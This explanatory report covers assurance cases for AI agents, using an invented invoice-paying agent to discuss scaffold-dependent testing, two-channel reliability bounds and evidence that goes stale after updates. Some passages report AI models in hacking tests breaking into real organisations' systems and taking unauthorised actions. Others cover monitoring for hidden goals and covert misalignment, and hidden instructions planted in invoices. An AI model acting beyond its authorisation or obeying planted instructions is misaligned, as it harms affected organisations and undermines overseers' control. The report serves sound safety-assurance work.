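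OpenAI gives no counts, and replaying a failure does not always reproduce it, so outsiders can't judge how much safer the system became. Replaying known failures also can't test for new ones. The account is stronger evidence that the original tests were inadequate than that the system improved, because a developer has little reason to exaggerate the flaws in its own tests. OpenAI found these failures because it started with a small group of users and watched what the model did. No outside company could have found them from the model's earlier scores.

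### Matching the test to the claim

Safety tests support different claims depending on the scaffold they use:

| Claim | Scaffold to test | What a good result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model cannot do a dangerous task | The strongest available, with a generous budget | Whether a better scaffold would succeed |
| This product behaves acceptably | The one that users will get | How the model behaves in other products |
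| The model has some safety property wherever it is used | Several that treat requests differently | How it behaves in scaffolds unlike those tested |

A claim that a model cannot do something must hold even when people build the best scaffold they can. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving the prompts, tools and structure of a scaffold for hacking tasks, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). With the same model, the improved scaffold raised the success rate by nearly 10 percentage points and needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. A developer who had tested only the old scaffold would have underestimated what the model could do and overestimated how many tokens it needed.

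Test results depend on the token budget as well as the scaffold. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), agents solved about 8% of the institute's narrower hacking tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised this estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. A safety claim needs an upper limit on the model's ability, but a test gives only a lower limit if the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out.

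METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared two commercial coding agents with its own simpler scaffolds in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Neither agent did significantly better, though much work has gone into both. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's basic loop, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of repeated resamples of the results. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's other scaffold in only 14.5% of resamples, which is also not a significant difference.

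METR quadrupled Claude Code's token budget to check whether it had run out of tokens, but the preliminary result barely changed. A likelier reason for the lack of major improvement is that companies design these products for users who check on the work, while the tests ran unattended. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help, although there was no user to reply. Earlier trials of the two products with a few other models had not produced major improvements either. But METR's integrations with the products were still rough, and the model trained specially for Codex might have done better there than GPT-5.

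These results are consistent with AISI's 10-point gain, because AISI tuned its scaffold to one kind of task, while METR used general-purpose products with few changes. The strongest scaffold for a dangerous task is therefore likely to be one built for that task, and an evaluator who tests only well-known products has not established the upper limit of the model's ability at it.

Because nobody can try every scaffold, a claim about an upper limit also needs a margin. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to set an upper bound on what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the following six months, partly by extending the trend of earlier results. Work on hacking at RAND, an American research organisation, shows how quickly a bound can go out of date. In an earlier study, people with AI help did not do significantly better on a set of hacking challenges and almost never solved the harder ones.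 Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code with newer models, which solved each in under an hour (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). Both the model and the scaffold had changed, so the result can't be credited to either alone.

A test of maximum ability is usually a poor guide to how a product behaves. AISI switches off safeguards in some of its tests, as Anthropic does in its hacking tests. Willison quotes AISI as saying that it deliberately disables developers' cyber classifiers, which detect hacking requests. This is because a refusal could be mistaken for inability, but customers get the product with the classifiers on.

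To find out how its agent will behave, the invoice company has to test it with the same prompts, tools, guards and retry rules it will deploy. The test runs have to be as long as real ones and include some invoices with hidden instructions. The company should also send the same requests to the bare model, as Lee and colleagues recommend. If both the agent and the bare model comply with a harmful request, the weakness was already in the model. If only the agent complies, something in the scaffold introduced the weakness, and the company should look for the cause in the logs of individual calls.

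A developer that sells one model to many integrators can't test all their scaffolds. It can test several, including at least one that splits requests into parts, and publish each result with a description of the scaffold. For sycophancy in Opus 4.6, it would report that the model resisted the user's opinion in 32% to 50% of cases across four named configurations, rather than only the bare model's 49%.

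## Where the claims of an assurance case should attach

The invoice company makes its top claim about the whole agent in its current configuration. Model developers mostly make claims about the model, because they don't know what their customers will build around it. The subject of the claim determines what evidence can support it and who can collect that evidence.

### Safe use of AI or safe AI

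Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue for claims about the system. They use "safe AI" for the attempt to make a model trustworthy in itself, and "safe use of AI" for engineering a dependable system around a model that nobody has to trust. Much of the argument had already appeared in their *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). It runs as follows:

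1. Harm comes from a deployed system acting on its surroundings.
2. Nobody understands how a model works well enough to assure it.
3. Engineers can assure checks that sit outside the model.
4. An assurance case should therefore treat the model as an untrusted black box and make its claims about the system.

### Harm and the deployed system

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats safety as a property of systems. It certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and it judges software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

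Experience with aircraft also suggests where assurance tends to go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby divide safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the surroundings to writing the final case. They say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The failures came from an earlier step, in which engineers confirm that those requirements cover every hazard. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had properly dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. A model developer can't confirm that the invoice agent's requirements cover every hazard, because it doesn't know that anyone will use the model to pay invoices.

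However, one model may sit inside thousands of systems, and some claims are better made once, for the model itself. Whether training gave the model a hidden goal does not depend on which company uses it to pay invoices, and integrators lack the access to weights and training records they would need to investigate. Companies that share a model also share its weaknesses. If 5,000 companies use the same model and a fraudster discovers wording that misleads it, all 5,000 are exposed on the same day, but each company's assurance case covers only its own losses.

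Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this. They warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. They also expect software to have some general quality regardless of how it is used, just as aircraft makers expect good metal.

Misuse and theft are harder to fit into Bloomfield and Rushby's argument. A thief who copies a model's weights can run them without any of the developer's safeguards, and no claim about the invoice agent covers that. They themselves list harms that come from what a system can do rather than from a failure, such as help with building weapons or attacking computers. For the most extreme threats, they answer that the real defences would lie outside the system and that the threats are remote.

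The second half of that answer looks weaker now, because models under test broke into the systems of real organisations within a year of the paper. The first half may be right, but people who plan outside defences still need a claim about what the model itself can do.

A claim can also attach to a company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) treats regularly assessing a whole AI company as more promising than assessing each model at release. Company-wide assessment suits the risk of theft and the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, because both depend on the company's security and monitoring.

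### What people can know about a model

Because nobody understands a learned model in detail, engineers have to resort to methods such as random testing and simulated attacks, which Bloomfield and Rushby believe "deliver very low confidence". Bloomfield and Rushby also compare relying on further training to make the model safe to letting a fox guard the henhouse.

Developers nevertheless build reasoned cases about models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of ends that nobody intended. One of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Several others concern alignment, including a claim that severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The rest concern mitigations such as monitoring, sandboxes and the security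 of the weights. For use by customers, whose scaffolds Anthropic does not control, the report says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm. This is weaker than its wording for most threats from Anthropic's internal use, where the company does control the scaffold.

METR examined this case in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring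 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a relatively lightweight review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The review supports Bloomfield and Rushby's doubts about alignment, but it does not favour claims about systems over claims about models. METR relied mainly on an upper limit to what the models can do, which is a claim about the models, rather than on alignment or on parts of the system such as monitoring and sandboxes. Such a claim may be the first to expire, because the next model may exceed the limit.

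A more practical objection to treating every model as equally untrusted is that the integrator discards useful evidence. In Li and colleagues' tests, one model refused nearly all direct attacks without any guard, while another complied with most of them. Such results can support a modest claim about a model, but a few hundred attacks can't show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 cases, so a claim that demanding needs stronger support.

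### Checks that need AI themselves

An external check can be much simpler than the thing it checks. Engineers can monitor the state of a reactor core from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without following the details of what happens inside. The invoice company's payment guard and the simple controller in a Simplex system have the same advantage.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that checking gets harder as AI takes over more of a system's work. A self-driving car contains plenty of conventional engineering, but a guard for it may still need AI of its own, because other software is poor at recognising what is on the road. A general-purpose model that does office work with some prompts and tools is at the far end of their scale. Specifying correct behaviour for such a system is hard, and checking for it is harder. Their argument is therefore weakest for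 general-purpose agents. The invoice agent is an easier case because its task is narrow and the company has records to compare its output with.

Where a check does need AI, they want checkers that differ from the monitored systems and are demonstrably more reliable. Differently built components can still fail together, so difference alone is not enough. Showing that a checker is more reliable takes testing, which becomes impractical when the claim concerns rare failures. A company that uses a model as its checker can still make a claim about the whole system, but mostly at failure rates it can measure directly.

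### What a claim about the scaffold assumes

Few assurance cases really treat the model as untrusted. The invoice company's case relies on clerks to notice when a payment held by the guard is wrong. If the company handles 2,000 invoices a month and the agent proposes a wrong payment on one in 1,000, the clerks have to catch two a month. If the model were wrong on 40% of invoices, they would have to catch 800 a month and would probably stop reading carefully. The claim about the clerks therefore depends on an unstated assumption about the model's accuracy.

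The break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests exposed assumptions of this kind. The tests assumed that the model had no internet access, but it did. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes these incidents and a separate one at AISI to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the AISI incident, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions. Containment had not failed in that case, because the setup was acceptable only if the model behaved well with the access it had.

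Checking afterwards whether such an assumption held can take a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts, including one with a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

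### Assumptions and guarantees

These objections suggest that the model developer should state the model's properties and the assumptions they depend on, and the integrator should show that those assumptions hold in its own system. Bloomfield and Rushby's position is closer to this than their slogan suggests. In their 2024 paper, they say that only application developers can analyse the hazards, and ask which general claims about a model would help those developers most. The 2025 paper calls for software interfaces that give application developers access to assurance evidence.

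For the invoice agent, such an agreement might contain these entries, with invented figures:

| The developer states that the model | Provided that | The company has to show that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| reads the amount correctly on 99% of typed invoices | the complete text reaches it, in one of six languages | its text extraction keeps every figure, and its suppliers write in those languages |
| obeys hidden instructions in at most 1% of attacks of known kinds | the prompt marks documents as documents | every call marks them, including retries |
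| refuses to help conceal a payment | it receives the whole request | no step splits the request or drops the supplier's email |

Each row is a conditional statement. If the company's text extraction loses decimal points, the developer's 99% no longer applies to this agent, though it is not false.

The scaffold's properties also hold only under certain conditions, and the model's and scaffold's properties can end up depending on each other. For example, the developer may assume that integrators will watch for misuse, while an integrator assumes that the model refuses it. Each firm's assurance case looks complete, but nobody has shown that anything stops misuse. Someone has to read both cases and find at least one protection that works without relying on the other firm's.

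The list of assumptions may also be incomplete. Cho and Gupta (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, give the example of a backup routine whose test confirms that the backup file exists and is unaltered. After a database upgrade, both facts are still true, but the company can no longer restore its data from the file. Nobody had listed the ability to restore as an assumption, so a review of the listed assumptions finds nothing wrong.

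*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to dividing safety cases at all. It responds to a proposal for separate cases about stages of a model's development, such as a "pretraining safety case", and argues that the stages affect each other and that a safety case is valuable because it evaluates the whole. The same objection applies to a case split between two firms. The FAA's practice suggests a partial answer, since it certifies engines and propellers separately but still requires a certificate for the aircraft. Similarly, the invoice company would use the developer's statements as evidence within its own single case. The comparison is limited, though, because a general-purpose model doesn't have a well-defined job as an engine does.

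### The safety element out of context

The car industry has a formal version of this arrangement. A firm that makes a microcontroller often doesn't know which car will contain it, or whether it will help control the brakes or the headlights. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, lets the firm develop the chip as a *safety element out of context*.

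The chip maker assumes a use, derives safety requirements from it and collects evidence that the chip meets them. It also records what it assumes about the rest of the car, for example that a separate circuit monitors the supply voltage. The car maker has to confirm that these assumptions hold in the actual car. If one does not, the car or the chip has to change, or someone has to show that the difference doesn't matter.

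A chip has a limited set of functions, so its maker can write down plausible requirements for it. A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because nobody has a specification of everything it might do. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through representative applications instead, but this helps only to the extent that real uses resemble the chosen ones.

A chip's error detection also works the same way in every car that meets the stated assumptions, but a model's properties can shift with details that nobody thought to state. For example, Opus 4.6 became more sycophantic when Gringras's scaffold split questions into parts. A developer would need to state an assumption about every such detail, and no complete list of them exists.

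A chip doesn't change once the car is finished, but the model in an AI system may. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI applications often depend on models that another firm maintains and may update without notice. Another difference is that ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, whereas a model can do harm while working as designed if its user intends harm.

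The scheme works better for narrow properties. A developer could assume that its model will be used to read typed invoices in six languages, publish error rates for that use and list the test conditions. That would cover step 1 of the invoice agent's task, but the company would still have to assure the other nine steps.

### Testing for one wrong payment in 10,000

The company's top claim is that fewer than one invoice in 10,000 leads to a wrong payment. The simplest way to support it is to run the agent on many invoices and count the wrong payments.

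As in the replay, about 30,000 invoices without a wrong payment support the claim with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no wrong payments in that many invoices would be 0.9999<sup>30,000</sup>, or about 5%. The company needs about 47,400 invoices for the same confidence if one wrong payment occurs, and about 63,000 if two occur.

A system that meets the claim can easily fail this test. If its true rate of wrong payments is one in 20,000, twice as good as the claim requires, the chance of processing 30,000 invoices without a wrong payment is 22%. At one in 100,000, it is 74%. To have a 95% chance of passing, the system must make a wrong payment only about once in 585,000 invoices, nearly 60 times better than the claim requires.

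At 2,000 invoices a month, a live trial of 30,000 would take 15 months. Replaying old invoices is faster, but they contain only old kinds of fraud. The result also applies only to the configuration the company tested.

### One complex channel and one simple one

A case that uses the system's structure as evidence can need much less testing. The measured failure rates of two separate systems can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. If they are, and each system fails on one invoice in 1,000, both will fail on the same invoice about once in a million.

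The multiplication is wrong because some invoices are harder than others. Suppose 1% of invoices are hard, and each system fails on 10% of these and on none of the rest. Each then fails on one invoice in 1,000. Even if they fail independently on the hard invoices, both fail on one in 10,000 of all invoices, a hundred times the one in a million that multiplying gives.

*Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. The work grew out of difficulty in assessing Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two protection systems could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and simple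 enough that its designers might claim it had no design faults at all.

For such a pair, call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault that would at some point make it fail. Then

probability that both fail ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

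If B is perfect, A and B never fail together. If B is imperfect, one can assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. Both then fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. A hard demand makes any fallible channel more likely to fail, but it doesn't change whether B contains a fault, which B's design fixes. Given the values of the two probabilities, A's failure and B's imperfection are therefore independent, and one can multiply their probabilities.

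In the invoice agent, channel A is everything that prepares a payment, including the model, its retries and its verifiers. Channel B is the payment guard. A wrong payment goes out only if A proposes it and B lets it through. (The guard will also hold some correct payments, a kind of error that Littlewood and Rushby analyse separately.) The more confident the company is in the guard, the less it has to establish about the rest:

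| Wrong payments proposed by the agent | Clean test invoices needed for 95% confidence | Highest acceptable chance that the guard is imperfect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | No guard needed |

In these tests the company has to count every wrong payment the agent proposes, including those the guard stops. If the agent proposed a wrong payment on 40 invoices in 100, like the unchecked model, the chance that the guard is imperfect would have to be no more than one in 4,000.

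### What the two-channel result assumes

Channel B has to be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be plausible. "Perfect" means only that it never commits the critical failure, however long it runs. Littlewood and Rushby list evidence that could support this claim: a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without a failure. They interpret *p*<sub>B</sub> as the share of imperfect programs among all those the same development process might have produced. Nobody can count those programs, so in practice the figure is an expert's judgement.

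A model-based checker fails this condition because it will certainly make a mistake if it runs for long enough. *p*<sub>B</sub> is therefore 1, and the bound is just *p*<sub>A</sub>. Such a checker may still reduce the number of wrong payments, but the company has to measure the reduction and can include it only in channel A.

The critical property also has to be the right one. A guard that never releases a payment contrary to the records is perfect by that standard, but it will still pay a supplier twice if the records omit the first payment. The two channels must also need little machinery to coordinate them, since a fault in that machinery could defeat both. A fault in a shared input could do the same. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for cleaning up sensor data, in software that had no separate backup. The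 supplier records pose a similar risk in the invoice agent because both channels rely on them.

The bound applies to a randomly chosen demand, but a fraudster sends the invoices most likely to mislead the agent. On those invoices *p*<sub>A</sub> may be close to 1, which makes the bound close to *p*<sub>B</sub>. The table allows a 10% chance of an imperfect guard for ordinary errors, but that would be much too high for fraud.

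Finally, assessors don't know the two probabilities, and their doubts about them may be connected. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that the agent always proposes wrong payments and a 1% chance that the guard is imperfect. If these doubts are unrelated, the chance that both doubts are correct is one in 10,000. If both come from one possible misunderstanding, such as whether amounts include tax, the chance is one in 100. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding an estimate of the chance of a shared misunderstanding. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives more cautious bounds that need only the assessors' separate beliefs about each channel.

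### A budget for wrong payments

The company can now divide its top claim among the ways in which a wrong payment could go out. One in 10,000 is ten per 100,000 invoices. Suppose tests have shown that the agent proposes a wrong payment on at most one invoice in 1,000, or 100 per 100,000:

| How a wrong payment goes out | Basis of the estimate | Per 100,000 invoices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The guard releases a payment that doesn't match the records | 100 proposals × 1% chance that the guard is imperfect | 1 |
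| The guard holds the payment, but a clerk approves it | 100 proposals × 4% missed by clerks | 4 |
| The payment matches the records, but the records are wrong | Audits of past payments | Must be below 5 |

The clerks account for more of the expected errors than the code does. The company could measure their miss rate by planting wrong payments in their queue. The 1 in the first row averages two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the guard never releases such a payment, and a 1% chance that it releases up to 100 per 100,000.

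The last row is the hardest to support. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than five payments in 100,000 follow wrong records, the company would have to audit about 60,000 payments, twice the original testing burden, and find no such error. However, this kind of error does not depend on the model, so the company can use payments from the years before it had an agent. Those payments would understate the error rate only if clerks caught mistakes in the records while processing invoices by hand.

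So only the first two rows contain a claim about the agent's accuracy, and only the first depends on the guard's code. A developer's published error rates could help establish the figure of one in 1,000 if the company meets the conditions attached to those rates.

### Templates and continuously updated cases

Several proposals from 2026 aim to make assurance cases easier to write and maintain. Lee and colleagues sort the parts of a case into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence. They also provide four reusable patterns for common problems and templates for combining the parts.

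One pattern, for tasks with no agreed right answers, is to argue that the new system is no worse than what it replaces. The invoice company might claim that the agent makes no more wrong payments than its clerks did. If the clerks got one payment in 500 wrong, about 1,500 payments without an error would support that claim with 95% confidence, far fewer than 30,000.

Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a "living" safety case that software updates automatically. Each component carries machine-readable claims, and fixed rules combine them into claims about the system. Zhao's example is a compound AI system, a chatbot that looks up documents before answering. The developers merge 8,000 documents rated 95% accurate with 2,000 rated 80%, and the software computes a new rating of 92%. After release, monitoring finds that factual errors have risen from 2% of answers to 5%.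 The policy requires a return to the previous version if errors exceed 4%, so the software switches back.

The example shows how the bookkeeping would work, but its rules for combining claims are weak. The 92% figure is right for a document picked at random, but if half of the users' questions concern the new documents, the relevant figure is 87.5%. Zhao also treats the chatbot as truthful if its documents are accurate and its search finds the right ones, although the model could still misreport what the search returned. Zhao presents the example as an illustrative proof of concept with a prototype.

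Feakins and colleagues criticise many recent safety cases for advanced AI for starting too late. These cases typically argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it doesn't crash in tests. They want a safety case to begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system is retired. Their worked example concerns deception and weapons-related capabilities in advanced models, not a product built around a model.

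Cho and Gupta tie each claim about a reusable agent skill to a version, a context and a list of findings that would defeat it. They illustrate this with an invented skill for reconciling invoices but ran no experiments, and they accept that existing methods might do equally well.

Lee and colleagues' proposal comes closest of these to a trial in practice, with a case study of an AI-based system for evaluating government tenders. A case study can show that the templates fit a real system, but testing whether they make a case more trustworthy would require writing down a system's claims and doubts in advance and comparing them with the failures that occur in use.

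## What happens when the scaffold or the model is changed or removed

The invoice company tested one configuration, which it will not run for long. The scaffold's makers may publish several releases a week, the model's developer may withdraw the version the company tested, and somebody may obtain the model without the code that constrained it. Each change makes some of the evidence in the assurance case out of date but leaves the rest usable.

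### A new scaffold around the same model

Developers often improve a model by training it further on records of successful runs. Each record contains everything that passed between the model and the scaffold, including prompts, tool calls and their results. A model trained on these records learns the task, but it also learns the conventions of the particular scaffold used in those runs.

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) measured how well the skill models gain from further training carries over to other scaffolds. They tested four open models that their makers had trained further for software repair, along with the two models these four started from, in other scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

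| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, the starting model | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, the starting model | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius SWE-Rebench | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

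The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, the scaffold that produced its training records. SWE-Lego fell even further, to 8.4% in OpenCode, because it wrote its tool requests in a format that OpenCode could not read, so most of its runs contained no actions. SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code because the length of text they trained on conflicted with a limit hard-coded in Claude Code. The table gives their scores after the team worked around this.

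Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the further training caused the dependence on one scaffold, because the starting models' scores vary less between scaffolds. The scores do vary less in percentage points, but the difference is less clear in proportional terms. Qwen3-32B had 72% fewer successes with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenHands, a larger proportional drop than for any of the three models trained from it. Mini-SWE-agent may be hard for models of this size. The trained models' OpenHands scores also come from the models' developers, so differences in testing may account for part of the drop.

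*Orchard* (2026) trained some models in one scaffold and some in another, then tested them all in both. The models solved 53.5–57.9% of tasks in the scaffold they had trained in and 19.0–28.0% in the other. Both groups did worse in the scaffold they hadn't trained in, so a difference in difficulty between the scaffolds can't alone explain the drop.

After the move, the trained models still scored higher than their starting models in 11 of 12 comparisons across the three scaffolds other than OpenHands. The exception was SWE-Lego, whose requests were unreadable. An integrator can therefore treat a good score in one scaffold as evidence that the model will probably be better than its predecessor in another, but not as an estimate of its success rate there.

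A much smaller change can do as much damage. Mu and Shen (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a model on simple web tasks, then reversed the order of the fields in the text describing each page. The right action stayed the same, but the model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%.

Their explanation starts from a common form of training, which rewards a model for success but penalises it for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Let *π*<sub>0</sub>(*a*) be the probability that the model chooses action *a* before training and *π*(*a*) the probability afterwards. Let *Q*(*a*) be the value of that action in the training scaffold, and *β* the strength of the penalty. For the best policy under these conditions,

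log(*π*(*a*)/*π*(*b*)) = log(*π*<sub>0</sub>(*a*)/*π*<sub>0</sub>(*b*)) + (*Q*(*a*) − *Q*(*b*))/*β*.

The model's preferences therefore reflect the values of actions in one scaffold. Suppose the invoice agent can search for earlier payments by invoice number, which leads to the right result 90% of the time, or by supplier, which does so 50% of the time. If the model had no preference before training and *β* is 0.1, training makes it choose the invoice number e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, times as often as the supplier. If a new release of the scaffold then breaks the search by invoice number, the model will still prefer it unless the prompt contains a warning against it or someone retrains the model.

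This also complicates the choice between two scaffolds. Mu and Shen divide an agent's performance into a ceiling, the best result possible in that scaffold, and a mismatch, the amount by which the model falls short of it. A new scaffold can raise the ceiling but score worse at first because it increases the mismatch even more. In their tests, every scaffold that did this beat the original agent once the model had trained in it. A company that only buys models can't do that training, so the score before training is the relevant one for its choice.

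Even rewriting a prompt can remove a behavior that a model learned. *CHART* (2026) studies agents trained to send several searches at once, which may stop doing so when a product team adds a persona to the prompt or translates it. The paper proposes training on a rotating set of prompts and replacing each one when the model has mastered it. Mixing formats alone seems less effective, since Nex-N1 was trained on records in several formats and its score still fell to 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

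Leading models depend much less on a particular scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of six comparisons between scaffolds showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8–7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. These results agree with the small average differences that Liu and Han found between established scaffolds. The large losses come mainly from smaller models trained further on a narrow set of records, as a company might do to get a cheap model for its invoices.

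A model can also behave differently in a new scaffold in ways that its success rate doesn't show. In an experiment in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B averaged 50.4 file-read calls per task in mini-SWE-agent and 17.3 in OpenHands. A monitor set to raise an alarm at 40 reads, because that was rare in OpenHands, would go off often in mini-SWE-agent. The company would have to reset its alarm thresholds even if the system paid just as many invoices correctly with the new scaffold.

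### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

The company may get a new scaffold without choosing one, because many agent products update themselves. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five open-source coding agents had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Users who notice a decline after an update tend to blame the model.

To isolate the effect of the updates, the team ran 35 successive releases of one of these agents, Qwen Code, with one model hosted on their own server. Each release attempted the same 50 software repairs twice. The success rate varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases scored best. The number of tokens per task rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

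Chance explains more of the variation in the success rate than Ben Sghaier and colleagues allow. The two runs of a release had different outcomes on 12.3% of tasks. With that much variation, 35 identical releases would typically show a gap of about 10 points between the best and the worst, and the actual gap was 16. A difference between two releases must be about 7 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The study is therefore weak evidence that particular releases made the agent worse at its task, but good evidence that months of development did not make it much better. The rise in token use closely followed the order of releases, so chance can't explain it.

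In one case, a version released a day after its predecessor had the same success rate but used 52% more tokens. Developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the scaffold presents results to the model. All the changes that the team linked to declines had passed all the project's automated checks, which test whether the code runs and not how well the agent works.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also sorted the changes by component. Declines most often accompanied changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context. Changes to plug-ins and security features were mostly harmless. These are correlations over 35 releases of one product, but they make sense because a model can react only to the text it receives.

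Gains from training a model in one version of a scaffold can survive an update to that scaffold. Thangarajah and colleagues trained a model on 576 successful runs in one release of Claude Code, which raised its success rate there from 42.8% to 52.8%. In a later release with different tool descriptions, the trained model scored 54.6%. Nobody ran the untrained model in the later release, so part of that score may be due to the release itself. In two other scaffolds, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the same training added only 1.6 and 3.8 points respectively, and the OpenCode gain, measured on 500 tasks, could easily be chance.

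### A new model in the same scaffold

Scaffolds can carry over to new models too. *HarnessNet* (2026) describes a scaffold that software automatically tuned for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on household tasks in a text game. The developers then tried the scaffold with two other models. Without it, all three models failed most of the tasks. With it, Gemma 4 succeeded on 68.8% and Ornith 1.5 on 49.5%. Ornith is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, while Gemma comes from another company, so a scaffold won't necessarily suit two closely related models equally well.

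Checks are more likely to lose value. Engineers usually add a check after an error gets through, so the checks in an old scaffold mostly target mistakes that earlier models made. A better model makes fewer of those mistakes, and the ones it still makes are more likely to be kinds the checks were never good at catching.

Suppose the invoice agent makes two kinds of error. Slips, such as a misplaced decimal point, are easy to detect, and the checks catch 95% of them. Misreadings, such as charging a repair to a plausible but wrong account, look normal, and the checks catch 20%. The new model makes a fifth as many slips and just as many misreadings:

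| Per 1,000 steps | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slips | 40 | 8 |
| Misreadings | 10 | 10 |
| All errors | 50 | 18 |
| Errors that get past the checks | 10 | 8.4 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 53% |

The new model makes 64% fewer errors, but the number of errors that get past the checks falls by only 16%. If the company assumed that its checks still caught 80% of errors, it would expect 3.6 undetected errors per 1,000 steps, less than half the true number. The checks are no worse at catching either kind of error. The new model is still an improvement in this example, but the company can't reuse the old catch rate in its new assurance case. A new model may also write amounts or dates in a format that a check rejects, which raises the false-alarm rate.

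In a system with several models, replacing one with a stronger one may not help. Thangarajah and colleagues had various models write plans for a smaller model to carry out. The smaller model solved 42.8% of tasks without a plan, 57.8% with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 54.2–56.0% with plans from Claude Opus 4.5, the more capable of the two. They suggest that Opus's plans may have required more ability than the smaller model had. Chance could explain the difference between the two planners, but there was no sign that the stronger one helped more.

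Newer models do not always behave better. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* that OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it did not stay well enough within the scope and authorisation of its tasks. A company whose agent automatically moves to the latest model relies on the developer to catch every such problem, including those that matter only for invoices.

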